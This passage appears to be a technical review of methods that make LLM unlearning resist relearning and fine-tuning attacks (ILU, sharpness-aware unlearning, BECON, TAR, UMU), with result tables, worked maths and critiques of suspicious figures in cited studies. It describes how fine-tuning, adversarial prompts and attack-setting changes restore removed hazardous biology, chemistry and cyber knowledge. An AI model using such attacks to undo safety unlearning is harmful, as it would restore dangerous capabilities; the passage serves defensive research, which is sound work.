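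The released models may also differ from the ones in the original paper. Fan and colleagues unlearned for 125 steps, while Wang and colleagues had used 2,000 for NPO on Zephyr, and both searched over a wide range of λ. If the released ILU models came from a shorter run or used a less suitable λ, their results would understate what the method can do. The RMU model without ILU came from Scale AI and the one with ILU came from OPTML-Group, so they probably differed in more than the penalty. The ILU model also started 6 points higher. The retest is therefore better evidence that a released ILU model can lose much of its forgetting than of how much the penalty helps.

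### Why a higher score may overstate recovery

A model can pick the right letter without being able to explain the answer, because a multiple-choice test only compares its scores for the four letters. Fan and colleagues found that NPO pushes the logits of all four letters down to similar values. This makes a correct pick without an explanation especially likely, since a small shift can change which letter scores highest. They also asked for answers in free text and used another language model to judge whether each one implied the correct answer. This was true of 70% of answers from the original model, 16% from RMU, 2% from NPO and 0% from NPO with ILU.

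The text that scored zero was often nonsense. In the published examples, the ILU models continue passages about viruses with rows of slashes and asterisks, or repeat the word "raw", both before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues count this as successful unlearning, but a model never trained on virology would more likely have written fluent, mistaken sentences. The NPO with ILU model in the retest also produced incoherent text, and the researchers who ran the retest attributed the rise from 27.2% to 44.3% to a shift in which answer letter the model tended to choose, not to real recovery.

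That explanation goes too far. Reordering the letters at random would leave accuracy near 25%, so a score of 44.3% means that the model's preferences had become related to the right answers. Some of this may come from better guessing, since the small rise in MMLU suggests that fine-tuning improved the model a little in general. But the preferences still contain information about the answers, even if the model can't express it in fluent text. Someone who wanted that information might need only a little more training to restore fluency.

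The retest also checked whether models could justify their recovered answers, and 40% of these answers were judged genuine for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. These figures come from small samples in a separate experiment, which cancelled a direction in the models' activations instead of fine-tuning them. Only about 60% of the answers that had been correct all along came with sound reasoning, so much of the poor reasoning predated the intervention. A smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, but the person judging the answers knew which models had produced them.

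In the activation experiment, cancelling the direction raised RMU's accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering 57% of what was lost. With ILU added, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 57.9%, a recovery of 61%. Since this involved no training, ILU must have left much of the biology knowledge in this RMU model's weights, and its protection came from making that knowledge harder to recover through arithmetic training. With NPO, the same technique restored 64% of the lost accuracy without ILU but produced no confirmed recovery with it.

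## Sharpness-aware unlearning: making forgetting survive small weight changes

ILU helps knowledge stay forgotten indirectly, through a penalty computed on another task. A more direct approach is to look for weights at which the knowledge stays forgotten even if they change slightly, for whatever reason. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method originally developed to help models generalise.

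### Flat and sharp regions

A loss surface plots the loss against the weights, with one horizontal direction for each weight. The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, so unlearning moves the weights downhill to a low point. That point may lie in a narrow pit or a wide valley, and a test right after unlearning gives the same score either way.

Suppose two unlearned models both have a forget loss of zero. Moving the weights a distance w in some direction raises the loss to 50w² in the first model and 0.5w² in the second. If the right answers come back once the loss reaches 0.5, they come back after a move of 0.1 in the first model and a move of 1 in the second.

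### Training against the worst small change

Fan and colleagues treat relearning as an adversary that adds a change δ to the unlearned weights. In the simplest case the adversary wants the exact opposite of what the developer wants, so it raises the forget loss as far as it can. The developer minimises whatever is left after the adversary's best move:

minimise over θ: [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + γ · L_retain(θ)

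The radius ρ limits how far the adversary can move the weights. Only the forget loss uses these perturbed weights, while the retain loss is computed at the original ones.

Finding the true worst change would take a search at every training step, so SAM approximates it in two steps. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, a small δ raises that loss by about g · δ. For a fixed length, this is largest when δ points along g:

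δ* = ρ · g / ‖g‖

SAM then computes the gradient of the forget loss again, at θ + δ*, and uses it to update the original weights θ. This requires one extra gradient computation per step.

For a forget loss of w⁴ with a single weight w = 1 and a step size of 0.05, the gradient, 4w³, is 4, so an ordinary step moves w to 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8. SAM with a radius of 0.1 first computes the gradient at w = 1.1, where the loss is higher, and gets 5.32. It then steps from the original weight to 1 − 0.05 × 5.32 = 0.73. SAM's step is larger because the loss is curved, which makes the gradient steeper at 1.1 than at 1. If the loss were linear, the two gradients would be equal and SAM would take the ordinary step.

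Putting δ* back into the loss shows what SAM is minimising, to a first approximation:

L_forget(θ + δ*) ≈ L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖g‖

The second term is a charge for steepness. SAM accepts a slightly higher forget loss if the surface around it is flatter.

### Other ways to smooth the surface

Fan and colleagues also tried four related methods. Randomized smoothing averages the forget loss over three random changes to the weights at each step, instead of seeking the worst change. A gradient penalty explicitly adds ρ · ‖g‖ to the loss. Curvature regularization penalizes the difference between the gradient at the current weights and the gradient after a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Weight averaging leaves the loss unchanged and averages the weights from several points late in the unlearning run.

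Researchers combined each method with NPO to unlearn WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B, then retrained the model on some of the forgotten texts. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was about 64%.

| Method | MMLU after unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After 20 examples, one pass | After 20 examples, three passes | After 60 examples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
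| SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Randomized smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| Gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| Curvature regularization | 43% | 25% | 38% | 48% | 57% |
| Weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 57% | 60% |

SAM did best in every test, but it mostly delayed recovery rather than preventing it. After 60 examples, the recovered share was 76% with SAM and 97% without. Weight averaging did almost as well as SAM after one pass over 20 examples but much worse after three, so a developer who ran only the lighter test would overrate it. The gradient penalty is the first-order version of SAM, yet it did far worse than SAM after three passes. Either the approximation leaves out something important or the two methods needed different tuning.

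SAM helped RMU much less. After relearning on 60 examples, RMU's forget accuracy was 64% without SAM and 60% with it. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them. Perturbing the first seven layers during unlearning, instead of those three, made RMU more resistant to relearning.

On MUSE's news articles, relearning raised the verbatim score from zero to 56.6 for NPO and 51.5 for NPO with SAM. The original model scored 58.3. On the Harry Potter books, the scores after relearning were 67.5 for NPO and 58.4 for NPO with SAM. A SAM radius of 0.001 did not protect the books' verbatim score, and a radius of 0.1 protected it most. But the larger radius also cut the model's score for knowledge of retained material from 34.7 to 23.9. The original model had scored 67.0.

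Smoothing had the useful side effect of blocking automated adversarial prompts. These prompts undid much of NPO's forgetting but had no effect on the models that used SAM or randomized smoothing. NPO alone had barely changed the first few tokens of the model's answers, but smoothing changed those too.

### Two versions of the 60-example test

Wang and colleagues used the same 60-example test to compare SAM with ILU.

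| Method | Forget accuracy before relearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48% | 63% | 94% |
| NPO + SAM | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| NPO + ILU | 44% | 50% | 30% |
| RMU | 32% | 64% | 100% |
| RMU + SAM | 34% | 40% | 20% |
| RMU + ILU | 32% | 46% | 44% |

They attribute SAM's lead to prior knowledge of the attack. This is partly fair, because SAM computes its worst-case weight change from the forget set, which the relearning test also draws on, whereas ILU's penalty never uses that data.

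SAM's lead may not be real, though. RMU with SAM ends at 40% accuracy in this table but at 60% in the original SAM experiments, although RMU without SAM ends at 64% in both. NPO with SAM ends at 46% in this table and 55% in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues publish 1 minus accuracy, and their values after relearning are 0.54 for NPO with SAM and 0.60 for RMU with SAM. These are so close to the original accuracies, 0.55 and 0.60, that they suggest somebody may have entered accuracies in those two cells by mistake.

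If so, the true forget accuracies are 54% and 60%, and ILU beat SAM with both base methods. Nobody has confirmed this. Different settings could also explain the gap, at least for NPO, where the two groups unlearned for very different numbers of steps. On either reading, SAM does better than no defence, but it is unclear whether it does better than ILU.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and a contrary result

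Fan and colleagues also tested unrelated fine-tuning, using 60 examples from AGNews, GSM8K or SST-2. After each of the three tasks, more of the forgetting survived with NPO and SAM than with NPO alone. But one pass over 60 examples is much less training than the full fine-tuning runs in the six-task experiments.

A later comparison, in *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026), was unfavorable to SAM. Li and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest, using TOFU and FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people. The TOFU scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, and the FaithUn scores are multiple-choice accuracy.

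| Benchmark and model | Forget score after relearning, NPO | Forget score after relearning, NPO + SAM | Retain score, NPO | Retain score, NPO + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.15 | 22.56 | 87.28 | 81.63 |
| TOFU, Qwen3-4B | 18.83 | 23.24 | 89.24 | 83.59 |
| FaithUn, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.46 | 11.74 | 56.25 | 50.60 |
| FaithUn, Qwen3-4B | 8.92 | 13.33 | 54.96 | 49.31 |

SAM's forget score was higher in all four rows. On TOFU, however, plain NPO left almost no recovery for a defence to prevent. Correct answers paired with the wrong questions score 19.7 there, so a model at 18.2 has recovered nothing measurable. The TOFU rows therefore test whether SAM does harm, and they suggest that it slightly weakens both forgetting and retained knowledge. SAM had little effect on plasticity. After fine-tuning, the Llama TOFU models reached 83.5% on AGNews without SAM and 83.6% with it.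 On GSM8K, they reached 38.9% without it and 38.7% with it.

The retain score drops by exactly 5.65 points in every row, and the forget score rises by exactly 4.41 points in three of the four. Separate runs on different models and benchmarks would almost never agree to the second decimal place, so the four rows can't count as four independent results. The SAM scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

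### How far a small perturbation reaches

Li and colleagues suggest that SAM falls short because one small perturbation doesn't track the accumulated changes of a long fine-tuning run. (Rehearsal methods, which simulate such runs during unlearning, try to fix this.)

A rough calculation supports them. The usual radius was 0.01. Spread evenly over 7 billion weights, a change of that length is 0.01 / √7,000,000,000, or about 0.00000012 per weight. With a common learning rate of 0.00001, an Adam-type optimiser can change nearly every weight by about 0.00001 in its first step. That step has a length of about 0.8, or 80 times the radius. The first step of ordinary fine-tuning may therefore move the weights outside the region that SAM explicitly protects, and hundreds more steps follow.

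The comparison somewhat understates SAM's robustness, because SAM's perturbation follows the gradient and so does far more damage per unit of length than a typical fine-tuning step. SAM also applies this perturbation throughout unlearning, which can lead the model to a region where the loss is flat well beyond the perturbation radius. The relearning results suggest that this happens to some degree, since forget accuracy after three passes over 20 examples was 41% with SAM and 63% with NPO alone.

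Flatness could in principle also protect against fine-tuning on unrelated data. The inner product g_F · g_D, which governs how far a fine-tuning step restores the forgotten answers, is at most ‖g_F‖ · ‖g_D‖. If g_F is close to zero, no dataset can restore the answers quickly.

But g_F here is the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss, which fine-tuning lowers, whereas SAM flattens the forget loss. When NPO's gradient multiplier has shrunk to 0.02, for example, the forget loss's gradient is one-fiftieth the size of the prediction loss's gradient at the same weights. SAM's penalty on steepness then almost disappears, even though relearning may still be easy.

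Fan and colleagues plotted the prediction loss around their models, and it was visibly smoother with SAM. But the plots follow two random directions. Such directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient that an attacker would follow, so the loss can look flat in these plots and still be steep along that gradient.

### Plateaus and badly conditioned losses

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, flatten the loss that an attacker would lower. They build on earlier attempts to "immunize" models by making that loss badly conditioned. The condition number κ is the loss surface's greatest curvature divided by its least, σ_max / σ_min. When κ is large, the surface resembles a long, narrow ravine, and gradient descent may creep along the bottom. For a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable step size, the standard result is

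squared distance to the optimum after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · squared distance at the start

With κ at 100, this guarantees that the squared distance falls to 37% of its starting value within 100 steps, but with κ at 10,000, only to 99%. The loss can still fall quickly when the guarantee is weak. For example, κ is 10,000 for the loss ½(100a² + 0.01b²). From a = 1 and b = 1, one step of size 0.01 moves a to zero and hardly changes b, but it cuts the loss from 50.005 to 0.005, which is nearly all the attacker could gain.

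Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a bound in the other direction. For usual learning rates it has the form

remaining loss after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) · initial loss − weighted sum of squared gradients along the way

where both losses are measured from the minimum. This guarantees slow relearning only if κ is large and the gradients stay small. They call a region of small gradients a plateau. In a bowl-shaped loss the two conditions depend on each other, because the remaining loss can be at most ‖g‖² / (2σ_min). With a gradient of length 0.1 and a least curvature of 1, the model is within 0.005 of the minimum and has practically relearned everything. With a least curvature of 0.001, the remaining loss can be as high as 5. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training on the full dataset at every step, so for a language model it is a guide and not a guarantee.

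Their method, BECON, pursues both conditions. Its plateau term imagines one step by an attacker and penalises the improvement that the step would bring:

L_plateau = weighted average over examples i of [ ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(θ − ρ · g/‖g‖) ] ≈ ρ · ‖g‖

Here ℓ_i is the prediction loss on one harmful or forgotten example, g is the gradient of that loss over the batch, and the weights are largest for the examples that the step changes most. The approximate value is SAM's steepness penalty applied to the attacker's loss. To raise the condition number without computing every curvature, BECON splits each batch into small groups, then makes the smallest group gradient smaller and the largest one larger.

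The plateau term seems to account for most of the improvement. Researchers trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on arithmetic mixed with 20% harmful examples. A classifier flagged 23.9% of its answers to malicious questions as harmful. Adding only the condition-number terms lowered this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term to 10.4%, and adding both to 3.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON for unlearning by combining it with NPO on Zephyr-7B and WMDP's biology questions. Relearning on 60 examples raised forget accuracy from 26% to 63% with NPO alone, but only to 36% with BECON added. Accuracy before unlearning was 64%, so NPO alone regained 97% of what unlearning had removed, compared with 26% with BECON. In the earlier experiments, NPO with SAM also started at 26% and reached 55%, so BECON looks considerably better, though the two groups' relearning runs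 weren't identical. The BECON run used four examples per update, so 60 examples amounted to only about 15 updates.

Longer training probably gets past the plateau. When the researchers fine-tuned their protected Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone, the classifier flagged 1% of answers as harmful after 5 passes, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased the harmful share from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

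### Whether a plateau also blocks wanted learning

A plateau on forgotten material needn't be a plateau for other tasks, because each dataset has its own gradient. The available test, again on the protected Llama-2-7B, gave fairly encouraging results. After fine-tuning, the protected model's accuracy on SST-2 was 93.5%, against 93.9% for the unprotected model. It was higher on AGNews (88.5% against 84.1%) but lower on GSM8K (16.0% against 18.2%). Before any fine-tuning, protection had also lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and by 0.5 points on MMLU.

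These tasks are easy cases because they are far from the harmful material. A much harder case would be a hospital fine-tuning a model on ordinary virology after the model had unlearned dangerous virology. The two subjects share vocabulary and basic facts, so a plateau wide enough to slow relearning of dangerous virology could easily slow learning of ordinary virology too.

Learning a wanted task may also move the model off the plateau. In the earlier toy model, with access a and storage s, the loss on the forgotten fact is ½(a·s − 1)². At a = 0 and s = 0, both gradients of this loss are zero, so even direct relearning makes no progress. The unrelated task, with loss ½(a − 1)², still has a gradient and trains normally until a reaches 1. The fact is still forgotten because s is still 0, but the gradient for s is now −1, so direct relearning would restore the fact quickly. A fair test of BECON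 would therefore fine-tune the unlearned model on an ordinary task before trying to relearn the forgotten material.

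## Rehearsing fine-tuning before release

SAM prepares a model for one small change to its weights, but a fine-tuning run makes hundreds of changes in succession. Rehearsal methods simulate such a run before release and adjust the model until the run no longer restores the unlearned knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these methods, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

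### How TAR works

TAR starts with an ordinary unlearning step called Random Mapping, which assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to match its activations on forget-set text to those vectors. Like RMU, this step replaces useful activations with noise, and fine-tuning easily undoes it.

The main stage has an inner loop that acts as the attacker and an outer loop that acts as the developer:

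1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, for example on forget-set text.
2. At regular points along this run, measure how confidently the copy predicts a fixed batch of forget-set text, and compute the gradient that would make it less confident.
3. Average these gradients and discard the copy.
4. On the current model itself, compute a retain loss. This consists of the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set plus a penalty for moving the activations there.
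5. Update the current model with a weighted sum of the two gradients, then return to step 1. The biology experiment repeats this 750 times.

In symbols, TAR solves

minimise over θ: λ_TR · average over simulated attacks of L_TR(θ + Δ) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where Δ is the weight change that a simulated attack makes when it starts from θ. An exact gradient would have to track how a change in θ alters each of the 64 steps. TAR treats Δ as a constant instead, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights. SAM uses the same shortcut with its single worst-case step.

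The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Earlier methods tried to make the attacker's prediction loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the loss explode in the first few simulated steps, after which it soon fell again. TAR instead maximises entropy, which for next-token probabilities p_j is

entropy = −(sum over j of p_j · log p_j)

Entropy is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. Training for high entropy at every stage of the simulated attack kept the attacker's loss high throughout, not only at the start.

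### Why it is expensive

Each of the 750 outer updates needs its own simulated attack, so TAR performs 750 × 64, or 48,000, steps of fine-tuning and discards them all. It also has to compute the entropy gradients, which adds another 12,000 gradient computations if it does this at every fourth step. Tamirisa and colleagues already save work by treating the points along one run as separate attacks of different lengths, since simulating each attack independently would take far more computation.

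Memory is also a problem, because the inner and outer loops each need an optimiser that stores extra numbers for every weight. The program has to move the outer loop's optimiser off the graphics cards while the inner loop runs. The experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used eight data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In the comparison with ILU, TAR ran for more than five days and ILU for about two hours.

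Shorter rehearsals would take less compute but protect less. Tamirisa and colleagues tried rehearsals of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and a real attack took longer to make progress as the rehearsals got longer.

### The first results and their correction

The 2024 paper reported tests against 28 fine-tuning attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions averaged 31.3% after the attacks, compared with 57.7% for RMU. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published a corrected version, with new models and 26 attacks that normally lasted 500 steps. The table gives its averages. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions, 47.8% on chemistry, 46.4% on cybersecurity, and 67% to 68% on the unrelated MMLU subjects.

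| Subject and method | Unrelated MMLU subjects | Forget accuracy before attacks | Forget accuracy after attacks | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 91% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | none |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 75% |
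| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 22% |

TAR resisted these attacks much better than RMU but lowered general knowledge scores by 8 to 13 points. In the 2024 experiments, a lower λ_TR reduced this loss but also weakened the protection. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the model scored 62.5% on the unrelated subjects, but its biology accuracy after the attacks averaged 40.8%.

The averages also hide some complete failures. Most of the 26 biology attacks left accuracy near the guessing level, but six raised it to between 52% and 68%. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result is a better measure of security than the average.

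Adding a new kind of attack to the rehearsal helped against that kind in particular. One combination of retain-set and forget-set training brought biology accuracy to 58.7% before TAR rehearsed a short version of it, and to only 29.7% afterward. This is encouraging for developers who can foresee an attack, but it suggests that protection depends heavily on which attacks they include in the rehearsal.

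### What independent tests found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR's public biology models and found the protection unreliable. They repeated some of the original attacks with the training examples in different random orders. The results varied widely, and in every case at least one run restored biology accuracy to over 60%. Small changes to the training settings, or a different implementation of the same training procedure, could also defeat the defence.

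Fine-tuning on the retain set alone also restored most of the lost accuracy. This result matters more for unlearning than the variation between attacks, because the retain set contained none of the material that TAR was supposed to remove. The knowledge must have remained in the weights, as it had with RMU.

Qi and colleagues also found that one public version of TAR answered far more of the dangerous questions correctly when the prompt used the model's normal chat format. They found that a later version fixed this but responded poorly to harmless biology questions and performed worse on a range of other tasks.

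The retest led Tamirisa and colleagues to find two mistakes in their work. The instruction data in their retain set had contained a lot of forget-set material, which explained the weakness to chat prompts. A bug in a software library had also made the test attacks reuse data orderings from the rehearsals. After fixing both, they found consistent resistance for about 500 steps and variable results by 1,000. They revised the abstract to claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of "thousands of steps".

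A later benchmark, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined refusals of harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about unlearning. Hossain and colleagues ran each attack with 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, TAR's public model scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model in the worst case. But before any attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of this gap came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues trained their own TAR models, they found a small benefit on one base model and none on the other two.

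Other unlearning methods share TAR's problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone even the best unlearning, and that methods that resist it longer tend to damage general knowledge and fluency. It suggests rehearsing a wider variety of attacks, since each existing method trains against only a narrow class.

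### When low recovery means that the model cannot learn

A defence can also prevent recovery by making the model worse at learning, which is why new-task scores mattered in the tests of ILU. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li and colleagues point out that TAR's retain loss can't detect this. The loss measures what the model can do before the simulated fine-tuning, not what the model can learn from that training. A model that barely responded to any training would keep its retain score and show very little recovery.

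Some of TAR's resistance seems to come from the attacker's training going wrong. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when the defence holds, the attacked model's general knowledge is also low. They regard this as the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that an honest user could end up with a poor model if some forget-set material got into the training data. Qi and colleagues traced two failed attacks to extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which they suspect changed the weights so much that the model broke. This explanation fits one of TAR's control experiments, in which the model without Random Mapping scored 47.3% on biology before the attacks and an average of 35.5% after them, even though the attacks were meant to restore its biology knowledge.

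TAR models can still learn unrelated subjects, however. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the dangerous biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The test was gentle, using a tenth of the lowest learning rate that TAR rehearses for biology, and part of the gain may have been the model recovering ability it lost during TAR. But in the six-task experiment by Wang and colleagues, TAR models also learned the new tasks slightly better than undefended NPO models did. The evidence suggests that TAR models tend to break when training involves the forgotten subject, but are not poor learners in general.

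A fair test of a defence therefore has to check the model both before and after fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) does this for harmful fine-tuning, marking cases in which a defence succeeded only because the model collapsed. It counts a model as collapsed once its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, has doubled. This check would miss a model that stays fluent but learns nothing. To detect that, the experimenter has to train the model on a new task and compare its progress with an undefended model's.

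### Why the reference needs the same update

Li and colleagues trace one source of lost plasticity to the way a rehearsal method protects retained knowledge. The method can require the defended model, after the simulated fine-tuning, to match a reference model's predictions on the retain set. If the reference is the unlearned model before fine-tuning, this requirement penalizes some of the changes that learning involves, because fine-tuning is supposed to change a model's predictions.

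Suppose a retain-set question has two possible answers, and the unlearned model gives the right one a probability of 0.5. A fine-tuning update raises this to 0.7. The defence hasn't changed anything yet, so the defended model also gives 0.7 after the update. Li and colleagues measure the difference between the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose gradient with respect to an answer's logit is simply

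gradient = defended model's probability − reference's probability

With the old reference, this is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so training pushes the probability back down even though the defence has done no damage. If the reference receives the same update, it also gives 0.7, and the gradient is zero. Suppose instead that the defence does damage, lowering the probability to 0.6. The old reference then gives a gradient of 0.1, which adds to the damage, while the updated reference gives −0.1, which repairs it.

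The effect on a new task depends on direction. Let g be the gradient of this retention loss, λ its weight, η the step size and g_task the gradient of the new task's loss. After one small step on the retention loss,

change in task loss ≈ −η · λ · ‖g‖ · ‖g_task‖ · cos(g, g_task)

If the cosine is negative, every such step makes the model worse at the task. A lower λ makes the steps smaller but doesn't change their direction. Li and colleagues measured the cosine at 21 points during one training run, using GradDiff, TOFU and Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine stayed negative with the old reference and approached zero with the updated one.

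Li and colleagues say that the update's effect on retain-set predictions must be ordinary learning, because the retain set contains no forgotten knowledge. This does not follow, because the updates they use in training come from relearning forgotten answers, not from learning something useful. The updated reference permits the side effects of relearning, so the method helps plasticity only if those side effects resemble the effects of learning a new task. The cosine measurements suggest that they do, at least in that one run.

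### Update-matched unlearning

Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), the method that Li and colleagues build on this argument, starts from a model that has already gone through GradDiff, RMU or another unlearning method. It adds a small set of trainable weights, E, to the unlearned weights θ_u and proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the defended model, θ_u + E, and fine-tune the copy on forgotten answers for 20 steps using LoRA. Record the total weight change after 5, 10 and 20 steps, then discard the copy.
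2. Add each recorded change, Δ, to the defended model and to a frozen reference, θ_u.
3. Apply the original method's forget loss to the updated defended model, so that it gives the forgotten answers less often.
4. Penalise any difference between the two updated models' predictions on the retain set.
5. Adjust E to reduce both losses, remove Δ, and return to step 1. UMU does this 100 times.
6. Fine-tune copies of the last five versions for ten steps on news classification, and use the results to choose which version to release.

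The combined loss for one recorded change is

L_forget(θ_u + E + Δ) + λ · D(θ_u + Δ, θ_u + E + Δ)

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on the retain set. Both models have to receive exactly the same Δ. If the reference went through its own fine-tuning run, it would end up with slightly different weights, and the loss would blame the defence for the difference. The update may also bring forgotten answers back in the reference, but this does no harm because the comparison uses only retain-set questions.

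UMU takes far less compute than TAR. It runs 2,000 rehearsal steps, which train only small added matrices. For a model with 3 billion parameters, UMU combined with NPO took 0.55 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with 0.15 hours for NPO with SAM.

### Results on real and invented people

Li and colleagues tested UMU on TOFU and FaithUn, with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. To measure recovery, they fine-tuned each model either on part of the forget set or on 1,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They tried several learning rates and training lengths and reported the highest recovery. Separately, they taught copies of the same models four new tasks.

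The table shows the FaithUn results for Llama-3.2-3B with GradDiff. Recovery is the percentage of forgotten multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly. It was zero for every model before fine-tuning. "Selection" is the final choice among five versions. Before unlearning, the model could reach 86.7% on AGNews.

| Method | Recovery after general instructions | Recovery after 10% of forget set | AGNews accuracy after training |
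|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff alone | 33.3% | 48.1% | 80.9% |
| Old reference, no selection | 10.2% | 11.7% | 76.6% |
| Old reference, selection | 8.1% | 8.9% | 78.9% |
| Updated reference, no selection | 9.1% | 10.0% | 82.4% |
| Updated reference, selection (full UMU) | 9.9% | 11.1% | 84.8% |

The old reference with selection allowed the least recovery, but it learned the news task less well than undefended GradDiff. Full UMU allowed almost as little recovery and learned the task better than GradDiff. Most of the gain in accuracy came from updating the reference, which added about 6 points on AGNews, while selection added about 2.

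UMU has a small advantage on AGNews because selection uses examples from the same dataset. UMU also improved on GradDiff by 3.5 to 3.7 points on the other three tasks, which were not used in selection.

The fall in recovery from 33.3% to 9.9% is hard to interpret because the benchmark's threshold for successful unlearning, 33%, is what guessing among three options would score. A model that scores zero must be avoiding the right answers, which requires some information about which ones they are. General instruction tuning may just have returned the GradDiff model to guessing, while UMU preserved the avoidance. The result after direct relearning is better evidence, because recovery reached 48.1% without UMU, well above guessing, and only 11.1% with it.

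On TOFU, Li and colleagues tracked how models recovered forgotten knowledge and learned a news task during the same 891 steps of training on AGNews. All models started at about 61% on the news task. The forgetting score measures word overlap with the forgotten answers, so a rise means that knowledge has returned.

| Method | Final AGNews accuracy | Forgetting score before training | Rise during training |
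|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 82.0% | 19.32 | 2.86 |
| Old reference, selection | 78.9% | 18.61 | 0.32 |
| Full UMU | 85.2% | 18.45 | 0.88 |

UMU learned the most and recovered little, but the run was a mild test, because even GradDiff's final score of 22.2 was only 2.5 points above the score for answers to the wrong questions. Direct relearning, which trained on a tenth of the forget set, was a harsher test. It raised GradDiff's score to 45.4 alone and 25.0 with UMU. RMU remained vulnerable, reaching 88.0 alone and 52.3 with UMU.

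In published answers to a question about an author born in Astana, the GradDiff model gave an invented name before it was retrained on 30% of the forget set and the correct name, Nikolai Abilov, afterward. The protected UMU model had learned to give a fluent but false answer, "Aidar Sultanov", and gave it both before and after retraining.

### Whether a weaker penalty would do as well

Li and colleagues tested whether keeping the old reference but giving it less weight could restore plasticity, using GradDiff and Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU. They measured recovery as the score after retraining on a tenth of the forget set. GradDiff alone had a recovery score of 45.4 and an AGNews accuracy of 82.0%.

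| Weight λ | Recovery, old reference | Recovery, updated reference | AGNews, old reference | AGNews, updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| 0.3 | 31.1 | 30.1 | 80.3% | 83.7% |
| 1 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 74.4% | 84.6% |

Every gain in resistance somewhat reduced the ability to learn when the old reference was used. With the updated reference, resistance improved with almost no loss of that ability, which is the best support for the argument about references.

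The steep fall in recovery as λ rises is odd, though, because λ weights a loss computed only on retain-set questions. At the highest λ, both scores are also far below the 19.7 that mismatched answers get. The models' answers had probably become very short or garbled, so the low scores may not reflect better forgetting.

### Reasons for caution

UMU's advantage over GradDiff may come partly from extra training. While adjusting E, UMU keeps the rest of the original method's loss, which for GradDiff includes ordinary training on the retain set. This could help explain the rise in the FaithUn retain score from 81.0% to 88.0%, and perhaps some of the gain on new tasks. Li and colleagues don't report a GradDiff model with the same amount of extra retain-set training. The comparison between the two references is safer because both versions had that training.

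The published numbers also contain patterns that separate experiments should not produce, as do the SAM scores in the same study. On TOFU, all sixteen of Qwen3-4B's forgetting and recovery scores for NPO, NPO with SAM, NPO with UMU, and KLUE (which edits only selected neurons) are exactly 0.68 points above those of Llama-3.2-3B. In each of the four combinations of model and benchmark, updating the reference adds the same number of AGNews points, to within 0.01, with or without selection.

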